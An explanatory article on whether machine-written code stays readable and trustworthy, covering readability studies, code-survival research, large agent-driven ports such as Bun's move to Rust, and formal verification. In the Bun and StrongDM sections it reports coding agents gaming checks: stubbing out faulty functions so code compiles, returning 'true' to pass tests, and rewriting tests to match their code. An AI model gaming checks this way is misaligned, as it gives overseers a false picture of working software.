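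The code may also not show why somebody wrote it. A human author can often explain an odd line, such as the wait before retrying a request to a bank. If an agent wrote the line, its session has ended, and the person who started it may never have known the reason. Human authors also forget their reasons or change jobs, as the missing history of the *Quake* constant shows, but agents can produce unexplained code much faster.

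The lack of recorded reasons is also the easiest of these problems to reduce, because an agent can save its reasons along with the code with almost no extra work. ALE-Agent's logs let contest experts work out how it arrived at its winning program. Seemann expects machines to need such notes too, because a programming language can't express every condition that a program relies on. But someone still has to find the useful sentence in a long log, and a model's explanation of its own work may be wrong.

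### Languages for AI

If people no longer read code, AI might not need to write in languages designed for people. Elon Musk predicted that by the end of 2026, people would stop coding because AI "just creates the binary directly" (24/7 Wall St., 2026). A binary is a finished program in machine code. Musk also told xAI staff that AI could make more efficient binaries than any compiler, according to engrlog's *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*. With less than a month of 2026 left, coding agents still normally write source code.

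*Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (Seemann, ploeh blog, 2026) raises several objections to having an AI write machine code directly. Machine code for one kind of processor doesn't run on another. A compiler can translate the same source code for both, but an AI without source code would have to write the program twice, and the two versions might behave differently. Programming languages also prevent mistakes that machine code allows. Many have a type checker, which rejects a program that, say, tries to add a date to a name. Some stop a program from writing outside its own area of memory, a common cause of security holes.

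There is also little to gain from writing the whole program in machine code. An agent could tune the machine code for the bottleneck and leave the rest in an ordinary language. This would give most of the speed Musk wants, and people could still read nearly all of the program.

A commenter on Seemann's July post suggested, as a compromise, keeping only the compiled program and using a decompiler to turn it back into text when someone wants to read it. Seemann replied that the stored program would still have to include its documentation, and that in that case one might as well keep the source code.

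The more practical proposals are for new languages that suit AI, and most of these languages would be fairly easy for people to read. Seemann wants as many automatic checks as possible, even ones that human programmers would find tedious. Ronacher wants types to be written out in full and functions to declare what they depend on. For example, a function that issues a login token would have to state that it uses the current time and random numbers. An agent writing a test would then know to supply a fixed time, and a human reviewer would notice the dependency too.

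NanoLang, which Jordan Hubbard released in January 2026, is an early example. Willison (2026), in *jordanhubbard/nanolang*, describes it as a small language with mandatory tests and a syntax designed for both AI and human readers. It translates programs into C, which is then compiled.

The main objection to a new language is that models learn from existing code, and a new language has none. Willison (2025) replies that most languages resemble older ones, so a model can often use a new one after reading a few thousand tokens of explanation and examples, especially if the agent can compile its code and correct the errors. Ronacher's experience with Zig, a young and fast-changing language, partly supports this. Agents could use Zig when they had the right documentation, but the results were not great.

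### Likely and avoidable causes

The amount of code is the most likely of the four causes to leave people not understanding their software, because it only requires that agents keep getting cheaper. Optimization will also produce some obscure code wherever speed is worth a lot of money, as it did before AI. People can still decide how much of a program to optimize and whether to keep a plain explanation beside the optimized code.

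When training makes a model's code hard to read, that is mostly the choice of the company that trains it. These companies have a reason to reward clear code as long as their customers read it. That reason becomes weaker if customers judge programs only by whether they work, and the experiments on mathematics suggest that code could then become harder to read.

The performance of AI agents probably won't determine whether code stays readable. Current agents do slightly better with clean code, so they have no reason yet to adopt a style that people can't follow. But clean code saves only 7% or 8% in tokens, which is too little to keep code clean if people no longer want to read it.

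## What readers and maintainers find in machine-written code

Researchers test whether AI-written code is harder to read by calculating scores from the code, giving it to people to work on, or following it through a project's history. Most of their evidence suggests that ordinary AI code is about as legible as human code, though it has different faults. Findings vary more on how long AI code lasts.

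### Lines, branches and warnings

The measures of legibility that are easiest to compute are counts. The simplest is length, since a long function usually takes longer to read than a short one. Cyclomatic complexity measures branching by counting the independent paths through a function. For ordinary code, this equals the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design*, give an example of a model tidying up its own code on request. This is a simplified version of the function before the change:

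```python
def describe(n):
    # Check the sign
    if n > 0:
        sign = "positive"
    elif n == 0:
        sign = "zero"
    else:
        sign = "negative"
    # Check if even or odd
    if n % 2 == 0:
        parity = "even"
    else:
        parity = "odd"
    # Build the result
    result = f"{sign} and {parity}"
    return result
```

And after it:

```python
def describe(n):
    if n == 0:
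        return "zero and even"
    sign = "positive" if n > 0 else "negative"
    parity = "even" if n % 2 == 0 else "odd"
    return f"{sign} and {parity}"
```

Both versions check whether the number is positive, whether it is zero and whether it is even. These three decisions give each version a cyclomatic complexity of 3 + 1 = 4. But the second has 6 lines of code instead of 13, and most programmers would probably find it easier to read. Renaming `sign` and `parity` to `a` and `b` would make it harder to read without changing its complexity. The inverse square root function from *Quake III* is obscure, but it has no branches, so its complexity is 1, the best possible score.

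The maintainability index combines several counts. Microsoft's version is

index = (100/171) × (171 − 5.2 ln *V* − 0.23 *C* − 16.2 ln *L*)

where *C* is the cyclomatic complexity, *L* is the number of lines, and *V* depends on how many symbols the code contains and how many of them are different. A higher index is better. If the other two values stay the same, doubling the number of lines costs 6.6 points, while an extra branch costs only 0.13. The index is therefore largely another measure of length, and it doesn't change when someone replaces every name with a meaningless one.

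Counts of static analyzer warnings can also mislead. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2025) compared human and AI fixes for 17 bugs that three models had all solved. The human fixes triggered 30 new maintainability recommendations, while each model's fixes triggered more than 400. But at least 360 of each model's total came from a single rule about cyclic imports, which are files that load one another in a circle. The 17 fixes by one model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, added only about 40 lines in total but triggered roughly ten recommendations per line, presumably because one new import can complete a circle that runs through many files. Without that rule, each model's fixes triggered about 50 to 60 recommendations, which is still more than the human fixes did.

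Sun and colleagues also reviewed 109 papers on the quality of AI-written code beyond correctness. Security accounted for about a third of this research, maintainability for 17% and readability for 13%. Studies comparing the maintainability of human and AI code had reached inconsistent results. In the team's two workshops, with 15 people from seven organizations, practitioners cared most about maintainability and readability. One company reported that small pieces of AI code were generally acceptable but larger systems were hard to read and maintain.

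When Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make its 17 working fixes more maintainable, only nine of the new versions still worked, and five of those nine had fewer warnings than before. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are probably better at improving code without breaking it.

### AI and human versions of 2,735 programs

Ye and colleagues went beyond a single count with a scoring model that uses four kinds of features: the wording of names and comments, the layout of the lines, the amount and variety of information in the text, and the shape of the code on the page. They trained it on 360 pieces of code that human experts had labeled as readable or unreadable. The best version used 25 features and agreed with the experts 77.5% of the time on code outside its training set, so a score for one function can easily be wrong. Averages over thousands of functions are less noisy, but they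 could still be biased toward a style that the model scores too highly.

Ye and colleagues took 1,000 functions from open-source Python projects and 1,735 problems from LeetCode, a site where people practice programming. For each LeetCode problem, they chose the human solution with the most votes from other users. All the human code was written before 2022, when few programmers used language models. Five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3, wrote their own versions.

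The AI version scored higher than the human one for 57% of the project functions and 51% of the LeetCode problems. The overall difference was statistically significant but small, and it varied by model. Gemini 3's code scored higher than the human version for 65% of the project functions, while GPT-5's did so for 42% of the LeetCode problems.

To study the faults, the team took the most readable of the five AI versions for each task and compared 1,000 of these with the human code. The AI version now scored as more readable on 81% of the project functions and 66% of the LeetCode problems. Having several versions to choose from helps, as it did in the speed tests, but here the team used the same scoring model to pick the AI version and to compare it with the human code.

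Two of the researchers then read the pairs and recorded what was wrong with the less readable version in each pair. The table lists the main faults.

| Fault | When the human code was less readable | When the AI code was less readable |
|---|---|---|
| Missing explanations | 60 | 10 |
| Inconsistent style | 58 | 15 |
| Needless complexity | 41 | 48 |
| Comments that repeat the code | 3 | 24 |
| Poor names | 22 | 21 |

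The human code was less readable in far more of the pairs, so it is safer to compare faults within a column than across a row. People mostly left things out, such as an explanation of a difficult step, while the models mostly added unnecessary steps, variables and blank lines, along with redundant comments. METR's maintainers had similarly rejected some AI changes for being wordy. The models also called outside libraries without explaining why, so readers who don't know them have to look them up.

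Ye and colleagues tested how prompts affect readability by giving Claude 4.6 each of 328 short problems in 16 versions. Adding a description of the desired style or a list of things to avoid made the code more readable than a bare request did. In a request that contained every part, the function's signature, which gives its name and inputs, helped most. But the differences between prompts explained less than 30% of the variation in readability. These improvements contrast with Kadam's finding that instructions to write high-quality code led to more warnings, perhaps because the instructions in Ye's study were more specific.

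The software company Atlassian found in 2025 that code from its GPT-4-based agent was about as readable as human-written code. The company was judging its own product, and the study is now mostly of historical interest.

### A board game with missing parts

Scores for single functions don't measure how well a model organizes a larger program. Zhang, Wen and Tempero (2026), in *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?*, compared programs for Kalah, a board game in which players move seeds between pits and collect them.

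Object-oriented programs consist of classes, each of which groups some data with the code that works on it. A common design rule is that each important thing in the problem should have its own class. Zhang and colleagues looked for six such classes in programs for a board game: the board, the game, the player, the pit, the house and the store. They analyzed 93 programs that postgraduate students wrote in 2021, before AI assistants were common, and 57 that students wrote for the same assignment in 2024. They also had three models write the program up to 90 times each, with detailed advice on design. Every program in the comparison passed the same 19 tests.

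| Author | Typical number of the six things with their own class | Programs with a class for houses | Typical share of the code in the largest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 5 | 78% | 31% |
| Students, 2024 | 4 | 63% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 19% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 12% | 52% |

Some of the AI programs were cleaner by other measures. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer code smells (patterns that often indicate a design problem, such as a very long function) per thousand lines than the students did, though Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more. Gemini 3.1 Pro typically put the whole game into one class when the prompt gave no advice on design, but used four classes when the prompt gave the most detailed advice.

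Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI programs are oversimplified. If someone later wants to limit how many seeds a house can hold, a class for houses gives them an obvious place to add the rule. Without that class, they have to find every line that adds seeds to a house. But the AI programs were typically only 160 to 300 lines long, and some programmers would consider six classes too many for a game of that size. The study didn't test whether people found the AI designs harder to change.

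The 2024 students' programs fell between the 2021 programs and the AI ones on many measures. This may be because some of the 2024 students used AI, but nobody recorded which ones did, and the 2021 and 2024 groups could have differed in other ways.

### The next programmer

The most direct test of legibility is to give the code to a programmer who has never seen it. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first stage, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, 75 new participants each received one of these programs at random and had to extend it without AI.

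The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whichever kind of program they received. AI didn't seem to create extra work for the next programmer, but the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Borg and colleagues had wanted at least 128 people in the second stage. With only 75, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.66 standard deviations and a 57% chance of detecting one of 0.5. Almost half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

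The experiment ended in January 2025, before coding agents were common. Its participants worked with an assistant, so they had probably read and corrected much of its output before handing the code on. An agent that writes a whole feature by itself might leave the next programmer with quite different code.

Programmers may also understand less of a program if they have AI write it. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short Java function by hand and another with a chatbot. The researchers then secretly planted four errors in each function, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. For comparison, the participants also looked for five errors in a function they had never seen.

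| Code | Errors found | Average time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

This experiment mostly measures memory. People reported finding 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. The unfamiliar code was AI-written for two of the three tasks, so it can't be used as a baseline for how legible human code is. One participant said human code was easier to understand and cited the unfamiliar function, which a model had written.

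The chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming and added about 30 seconds to the search for errors, which seems worthwhile for a function this small. Several participants expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well. Ten admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

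The chatbot ran Qwen3-32B, a small model that made mistakes on one of the tasks, so participants had to read and correct its code. A stronger model would give them less reason to read it. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used a coding agent did substantially worse on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Agents have since become a normal way to write software, so people may now understand less of the code they produce than the chatbot result suggests.

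### How long agent code lasts

Experiments last for hours, but projects may keep code for years, so several teams have tracked merged lines of code to see when somebody next changed or deleted each one. A line may go unchanged because nobody uses the feature it belongs to, or because it is so obscure that nobody dares to touch it, so survival doesn't necessarily mean that the line is good.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Comparing agent and human lines within each project, they found that agent lines changed at an 11% higher rate (hazard ratio 1.11). However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.85 to 1.45, so there may be no difference.

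The reasons for the changes differed. Within 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of the agent lines and 2.7% of the human ones. Agent code also set off 1.14 times as many security warnings per line as human code, and 1.51 times as many serious ones. In projects that merged more changes without review, agent code tended to need more changes relative to human code. But the six project characteristics that Xia and Miller examined, including review, together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

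*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) is more favorable to agents. It followed about 649,000 lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025 and found that agent-written lines changed less often than human-written ones (hazard ratio 0.83). The difference was significant when every pull request counted equally, but not when every line did.

Rahman and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show why it matters whether changes are counted by lines or by pull requests. One of 100 human pull requests adds 10,000 lines, which somebody reformats a week later, and each of the others adds 10 lines that nobody ever changes. The share of human code that changed is then 91% by lines but only 1% by pull requests.

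Rahman, Begoug and Shihab later analyzed the same data in 88 ways in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Almost none of the analyses showed code from agents working under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, changing sooner than human code. The results for Devin, which works more independently, depended on how the analysis treated lines from the same project. When every line was treated as independent, Devin's code changed sooner than human code in 15 of 22 analyses. Lines in one project often change together, and after the researchers allowed for this, only three analyses still showed the effect, no more than chance would produce.

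The same reanalysis casts some doubt on Xia and Miller's finding about bug fixes, because the result depends on how researchers decide what a change was for. Rules that look for words such as "fix" in the description agreed poorly with human readers, scoring 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their own check of 100 changes gave 0.94, so their labels may be more accurate than those from simple rules. Agent code may well need more bug fixes, but the evidence isn't yet firm.

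These studies identify which agent made a change, but they don't compare the models the agents ran on. The pull requests that Rahman and colleagues studied date from August 2025 or earlier, and Xia and Miller's data ends in May 2026. Code from the models of autumn 2026 hasn't existed long enough for a comparable test.

### Code tuned for speed

Near-parity on ordinary code is weak evidence about highly optimized code. Ye and colleagues asked models for a working function, not the fastest possible one, and people had no special reason to make the Kalah programs or the web application fast. In such tasks, a model trained on human code can write as people usually do. A search that rewards only speed favors code that departs from those habits whenever doing so makes it faster.

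The samples also leave out much of the code that would be hardest to read. The survival studies cover only merged changes, so where maintainers reviewed the code, they could reject anything they couldn't follow. Ye and colleagues used only human-written functions of 5 to 100 lines that came with a description.

Automatic scores might not show that code is hard to understand. Massalin's sign function has four instructions and no branches, so it scores very well on length and cyclomatic complexity. But readers can't understand it without knowing how the carry works, and neither score measures how much a reader has to know.

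The limited evidence on how easily people can read and maintain AI-optimized code is mixed. The models in SWE-fficiency often added shortcuts for special cases, which gave maintainers more code to look after, and Anthropic's performance engineers spend part of their time simplifying Claude's code. But contest experts could follow ALE-Agent's winning program. A better test would be to give engineers two equally fast programs, one written by an expert and one by a machine, and measure how long they take to fix the same bug in each.

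## Relying on code that nobody has read

A team that doesn't read its AI-written source code has to check it in some other way. Some programmers think they could stop reading such code, just as they stopped reading their compilers' output long ago, but the reasons for trusting compilers mostly don't apply to language models yet.

### Why programmers trust compilers

A compiler translates a language with precise rules. In C, for example, dividing the whole number −7 by 2 gives −3, because the C standard requires compilers to drop the fraction. People who disagree about whether the machine code is right can check the standard. The same compiler also normally produces the same machine code from the same source code and settings, so a programmer who finds a fault can reproduce and report it. Popular compilers have been used for decades on millions of programs, so somebody else has usually run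 into a bug first.

Compilers still have bugs. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah looked for them with a tool that writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers and compares what the compiled programs print (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). If four versions of a program print 17 and the fifth prints 12, the fifth compiler probably has a bug. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning.

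CompCert, a C compiler built by Xavier Leroy's team in France, did much better than the rest. It has a computer-checked proof that the machine code does only what the source code allows. The Utah team tested it for about six years of processor time and found no wrong machine code from the parts that the proof covered, though they did find bugs in the other parts. In Leroy's 2009 comparison, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with a common setting of GCC, a widely used free compiler.

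Unlike source code given to a compiler, a request to a language model has no rules that fix its meaning. "Stop sending people two catalogues" could describe many different programs, and a model may write a different one each time. This matters little as long as the team keeps the program and not just the request. But if someone later changes the request and has the model start again, details that nobody mentioned may change too. A new program also has no history of use. When compiled code fails, programmers can go back to the source code, but a team that doesn't read its source code has nothing clearer to consult.

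The comparison works better for a port, which is a rewrite of an existing program in another language. The old program defines what the new one should do, almost as precisely as the C standard does for a compiler. Several of the largest AI projects of 2026 were ports.

### Bun's million lines

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig, and it kept having memory bugs, such as using memory after giving it back. The Rust compiler rejects most code with this kind of bug. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to port it to Rust. Up to 64 copies of Claude working at once did it in 11 days for about $165,000. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December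 2025.

The main check was Bun's existing test suite, which is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests make about 1.39 million checks. Sumner merged the port once every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed by hand that the tests had run.

The port added just over a million lines. At 2,000 lines a day, one careful reader would need about 500 working days to read them. Sumner read the agents' translation guide, watched their output and compared a lot of the new code with the old, but relied on tests and AI reviewers for the rest. Some agents got the program to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones, and others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner usually responded to mistakes by changing the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code. For example, Sumner had the reviewing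 agents reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

The port broke at least 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed. One fault came from a line like this:

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result. In the Zig version, both steps always ran. Rust leaves everything inside `debug_assert!` out of the version that users get, so that version no longer added the file. As a result, one of Bun's tools for web developers stopped updating pages properly in some cases. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so a human reviewer could easily have missed the difference too. In another case, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the old program used 2,048. That cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects needed more.

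Even so, the port seems to have been a success. The new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version and is 2% to 5% faster in Sumner's tests. Claude Code has used it since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison independently checked that Claude Code uses the new version by searching the program for the names of Rust files, and found 563 (Willison, 2026).

The agents translated Bun almost line by line, though, so its engineers, who knew the old version, can still find their way around the new one and read any part that breaks. Bun therefore isn't a test of illegible code.

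### Checking against a program that works

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote Anthropic's C compiler from scratch in Rust. The work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, could compile Linux for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini left the programming to the agents and mostly worked on the tests, because an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem.

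The core of Linux, called the kernel, was hard to test because it either starts or doesn't. All 16 agents kept finding the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by using GCC for comparison:

1. Compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler.
2. If the kernel works, the new compiler handled its share correctly.
3. If it doesn't, give some of those files back to GCC and try again, until only the faulty ones are left.

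If the new compiler was given 1,000 files and mishandled one, the agents could find that file in about ten tries by halving the group each time. Some faults appeared only when it handled two particular files together, so the agents also had to search for pairs.

This project had more trouble later than Bun did. New features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining limitations but didn't fully succeed. Even with all its optimizations on, the compiler produced slower programs than GCC with all optimizations off. Carlini considered the code reasonable but far below an expert's standard. The compiler expert Chris Lattner read it and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). A 99% pass rate is also less reassuring for a compiler than for most programs, because a fault in a compiler can affect everything it compiles. Much stronger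 models have come out since Carlini published these results in February.

Comparing new code with an old version is simpler when the old version is complete. Willison (2026) reports that a developer of the web browser Ladybird used agents to port part of its JavaScript engine to about 25,000 lines of Rust. The old and new versions had to produce byte-for-byte identical output.

A comparison like this covers only the inputs that somebody tries, and a new version that matches the old one keeps its bugs. *Rewriting Scientific Software with Agents* (Turner, 2026) describes an add-on for Claude Code that tries to find the gaps. It runs both versions on the same inputs, makes up unusual cases, and then plants deliberate errors to see whether the tests catch them. Suppose a program should accept anyone who is at least 18, and the tool changes this to "over 18". If every test still passes, no test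 covers someone who is exactly 18. The tool's top label, "PROVEN", means only that the new version passed these tests, which is much weaker than a mathematical proof.

GitHub relied on tests but also kept human reviewers. Stephen Toub, a GitHub engineer, led the port of the software that runs the company's Copilot agent from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. The port took 14.5 weeks and about $120,000 in tokens. The team split the work into 128 pull requests and released new versions throughout, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026).

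That makes more than 6,000 lines per pull request on average, which is a lot to review properly. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that no human read all 800,000 lines. GitHub also introduced the new version gradually. GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's command-line tool was running on it by late August, but the fastest way of using the new version was still optional in early October. If the tests and reviewers had missed a fault in that option, it would have affected only the people who had turned it on.

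### Models that review other models

A model can also read the code. GitHub's reviewing model has examined a great many changes, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. In the Bun project, at least two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw only the change, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

These reviewers found serious faults in code that the compiler had accepted. In one case, Bun called another library to close a connection and then immediately freed the connection's memory. The library closed the connection a moment later, so it would have used the freed memory and then freed it again.

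How much a second reviewer adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss only 1%, but if they miss the same faults, they still miss 10% and the second review adds nothing. Two copies of one model probably fall somewhere in between. The reviewers and the tests both missed the 19 faults in Bun.

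Uber uses AI reviewers to reduce the work of human review without replacing it. Agents in its AutoClean system remove old feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on and off, along with the code they control. According to InfoQ's *Uber Autoclean Removes 1 Million Lines of Stale Code* (2026), a separate system checks the agents' changes before the team that owns the code reviews them. The automatic checks should catch most of the obvious faults before people see a change.

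### Proofs and the empty list

Formal verification doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right tests, but somebody first has to write the specification in formal logic, and it is easy to leave something out. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers, with this specification:

*No number in the output is larger than the number after it.*

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification perfectly, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order. A proof checker would accept it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and even that needs care. Here are three possible outputs for the input 3, 1, 3:

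| Output | In order | Same values as the input | Each value appears as often as in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty list | yes | no | no |
| 1, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 1, 3, 3 | yes | yes | yes |

A program can still meet the requirement in the third column if it throws away duplicates. Only the requirement in the last column, together with the rule about order, leaves exactly one correct answer for every list of numbers.

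Proving that a particular program meets this specification can be fairly simple. Suppose the program takes the items one at a time and puts each into its proper place in a new list. The new list starts empty, so it is in order. Putting one more item in the right place keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of that item. The list is therefore correct after every step, however long the input is. A proof checker checks this argument in full detail, so a person who trusts the checker only has to read the specification, not the program.

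The specification may still omit something users need. For example, it doesn't limit how long the sorting takes. If the items are customers instead of numbers, it also doesn't determine the order of two customers with the same surname, which matters if the office expects the older account to come first.

By 2025, language models could write verified programs fairly well in some languages. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models 12,504 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that they met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean. Dafny fills in many steps of a proof automatically, while Lean usually needs more of them spelled out. *VERINA* (2025) also found that models did poorly at proofs in Lean. With one attempt at each task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote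 correct code for 61.4% of the tasks but proved it correct for only 3.6%.

These scores are well out of date. In 2026, Gemini 4 agents produced Lean proofs for their new quantum programs, and other AI systems used Lean to check proofs of famous open problems. For many programs, finding a proof may soon be easier than writing a complete specification. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a short formal description of what a web browser should do, or of when two names on a mailing list belong to the same customer.

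A partial specification can still be useful. Rust's compiler guarantees that ordinary Rust code never frees the same memory twice, whatever input it gets. Programmers can switch off some of the compiler's checks by marking code as `unsafe`, and about 4% of Bun's Rust code is marked this way. Someone looking for memory bugs could read that 4% first.

### Teams that ban human review

StrongDM, which makes software that controls who can use a company's systems, has gone further than any of these projects. Its AI team has a rule that people must not write code and another that they must not review it (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). The team, which started with three engineers in July 2025, writes specifications and describes situations the software has to handle, and agents do the rest.

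Ordinary tests didn't work well enough for this. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing `return true`, which answers "yes" to every question, or by rewriting the test to match its code. The team therefore describes how customers use the product in what it calls scenarios, and often keeps these outside the code. It also built imitations of services such as Slack and Google Docs, so that agents can run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services. A language model then judges what share of the runs would probably satisfy a user.

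The share of simulated users who get what they need is a poor measure of security. A result of 990 out of 1,000 would be good for a tool that files expenses, but in a product like StrongDM's, one of the other ten could be a former employee who can still log in. An attacker will also look for the situations that the scenarios left out.

Other teams insist that people stay responsible for the code. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) describes an approach in which humans remain fully accountable for every line they release. Microsoft takes a similar approach with .NET, a widely used set of programming tools. In a long trial, human maintainers requested all 878 pull requests that its coding agent opened, and the team merged 535 of them.

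Human review doesn't guarantee security either. People have overlooked serious vulnerabilities in code that anyone could read, and in 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a compiler could add a secret back door to a program whose source code looked harmless. Agents can also test more attacks than a person would have time for. Since the port, Bun's team has run its parsers, the parts that read code and data files, on 100 billion automatically generated inputs, which led to about 15 pull requests. Claude writes the fixes, but people still review them.

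### When unread code fails

The case for human review is strongest when code fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) accepts that agents may write better code than people. The main risk it raises is that when the code fails, nobody will know why or how to fix it.

Supporters of software factories can answer that agents will find and fix the fault. Bun's experience supports this, but the agents working on Carlini's compiler often broke one thing while fixing another. Starting again is also easier than it used to be. But users come to depend on details that aren't in any specification. Before its port to Rust, for instance, Bun could read a certain kind of text file even with a stray byte at the end. The new version crashed on such files until the team restored the old behavior.

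Old software is full of hidden details like these. *Brownfield Agentic Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) mentions the view that agent-written code has the same problem from the first day.

The law is also unclear about who pays for the damage. If StrongDM's software let an intruder in, the blame could fall on its engineers, the company or the developer of the model. Stanford Law School points out that software contracts still use disclaimers from decades ago, when people wrote and reviewed the code. If a customer asks how StrongDM tested a product, the company can honestly report the satisfaction score, but the customer has no standard for judging whether the score is high enough.

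The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, may remove some of this uncertainty. It treats software as a product, so someone injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless, and it makes little difference whether anyone read the code. But the directive mainly protects private individuals, and most of StrongDM's customers are companies, which would still depend on their contracts.

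Loss of skill is harder to notice than a bug or a lawsuit. If the agents fix every fault for two years, there may be nobody on the team who can fix the first one that the agents can't. The experiments on chatbot users suggest that skills could fade quickly, since the people who relied most on the chatbot understood their own code least, even when it was one short function. Programmers who use compilers regularly practice reading source code, but a team that follows StrongDM's rules gets no such practice unless it sets time aside.

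## Forecasts of when AI will write all code

StrongDM's AI team doesn't allow people to write code, so by one definition AI already writes all the code there. The company's engineers still decide what the software should do, and it would presumably struggle without them. Forecasts of when AI will take over programming can differ by decades depending on whether "taking over" means writing all the code or also replacing the engineers.

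### A milestone that asked for readable code

In a survey from 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones. One was to write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort". Quicksort is a standard way of sorting a list. It picks one item, puts the smaller items before it and the larger ones after it, and then sorts each group in the same way:

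```python
def quicksort(items):
    if len(items) <= 1:
        return items
    pivot, *rest = items
    smaller = [x for x in rest if x < pivot]
    larger = [x for x in rest if x >= pivot]
    return quicksort(smaller) + [pivot] + quicksort(larger)
```

This version is concise and readable, but it builds new lists at every step. A more efficient version rearranges the items inside the original list but takes longer to read, so even a program this small is hard to make concise, readable and efficient at once. The question also specified that the AI would get only a definition of a sorted list and a few examples of quicksort at work, so it would have to infer the method.

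Together, the 36 researchers who considered this milestone gave it a 50% chance of happening within 8.2 years, or by about 2024. Their answers depended on how the question was asked. Some were asked when the chance would reach 50%, and their median answer was ten years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) lists 17 of these answers, ranging from one to 25 years.

AI reached the milestone early, but sources disagree about when. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates it to 2021, when OpenAI released Codex. Levermore (2023), who scored all 32 forecasts, counted it as reached by February 2023. Yet according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, researchers surveyed in 2022 still expected it in about 2027. Perhaps they assumed that a question about the future must concern something AI couldn't do yet, or took the question's strict wording seriously.

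The 2016 group forecast well overall. By Levermore's estimate, they had expected about nine of the 32 milestones by early 2023, and ten had happened. AI had progressed faster than they expected in coding and writing, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

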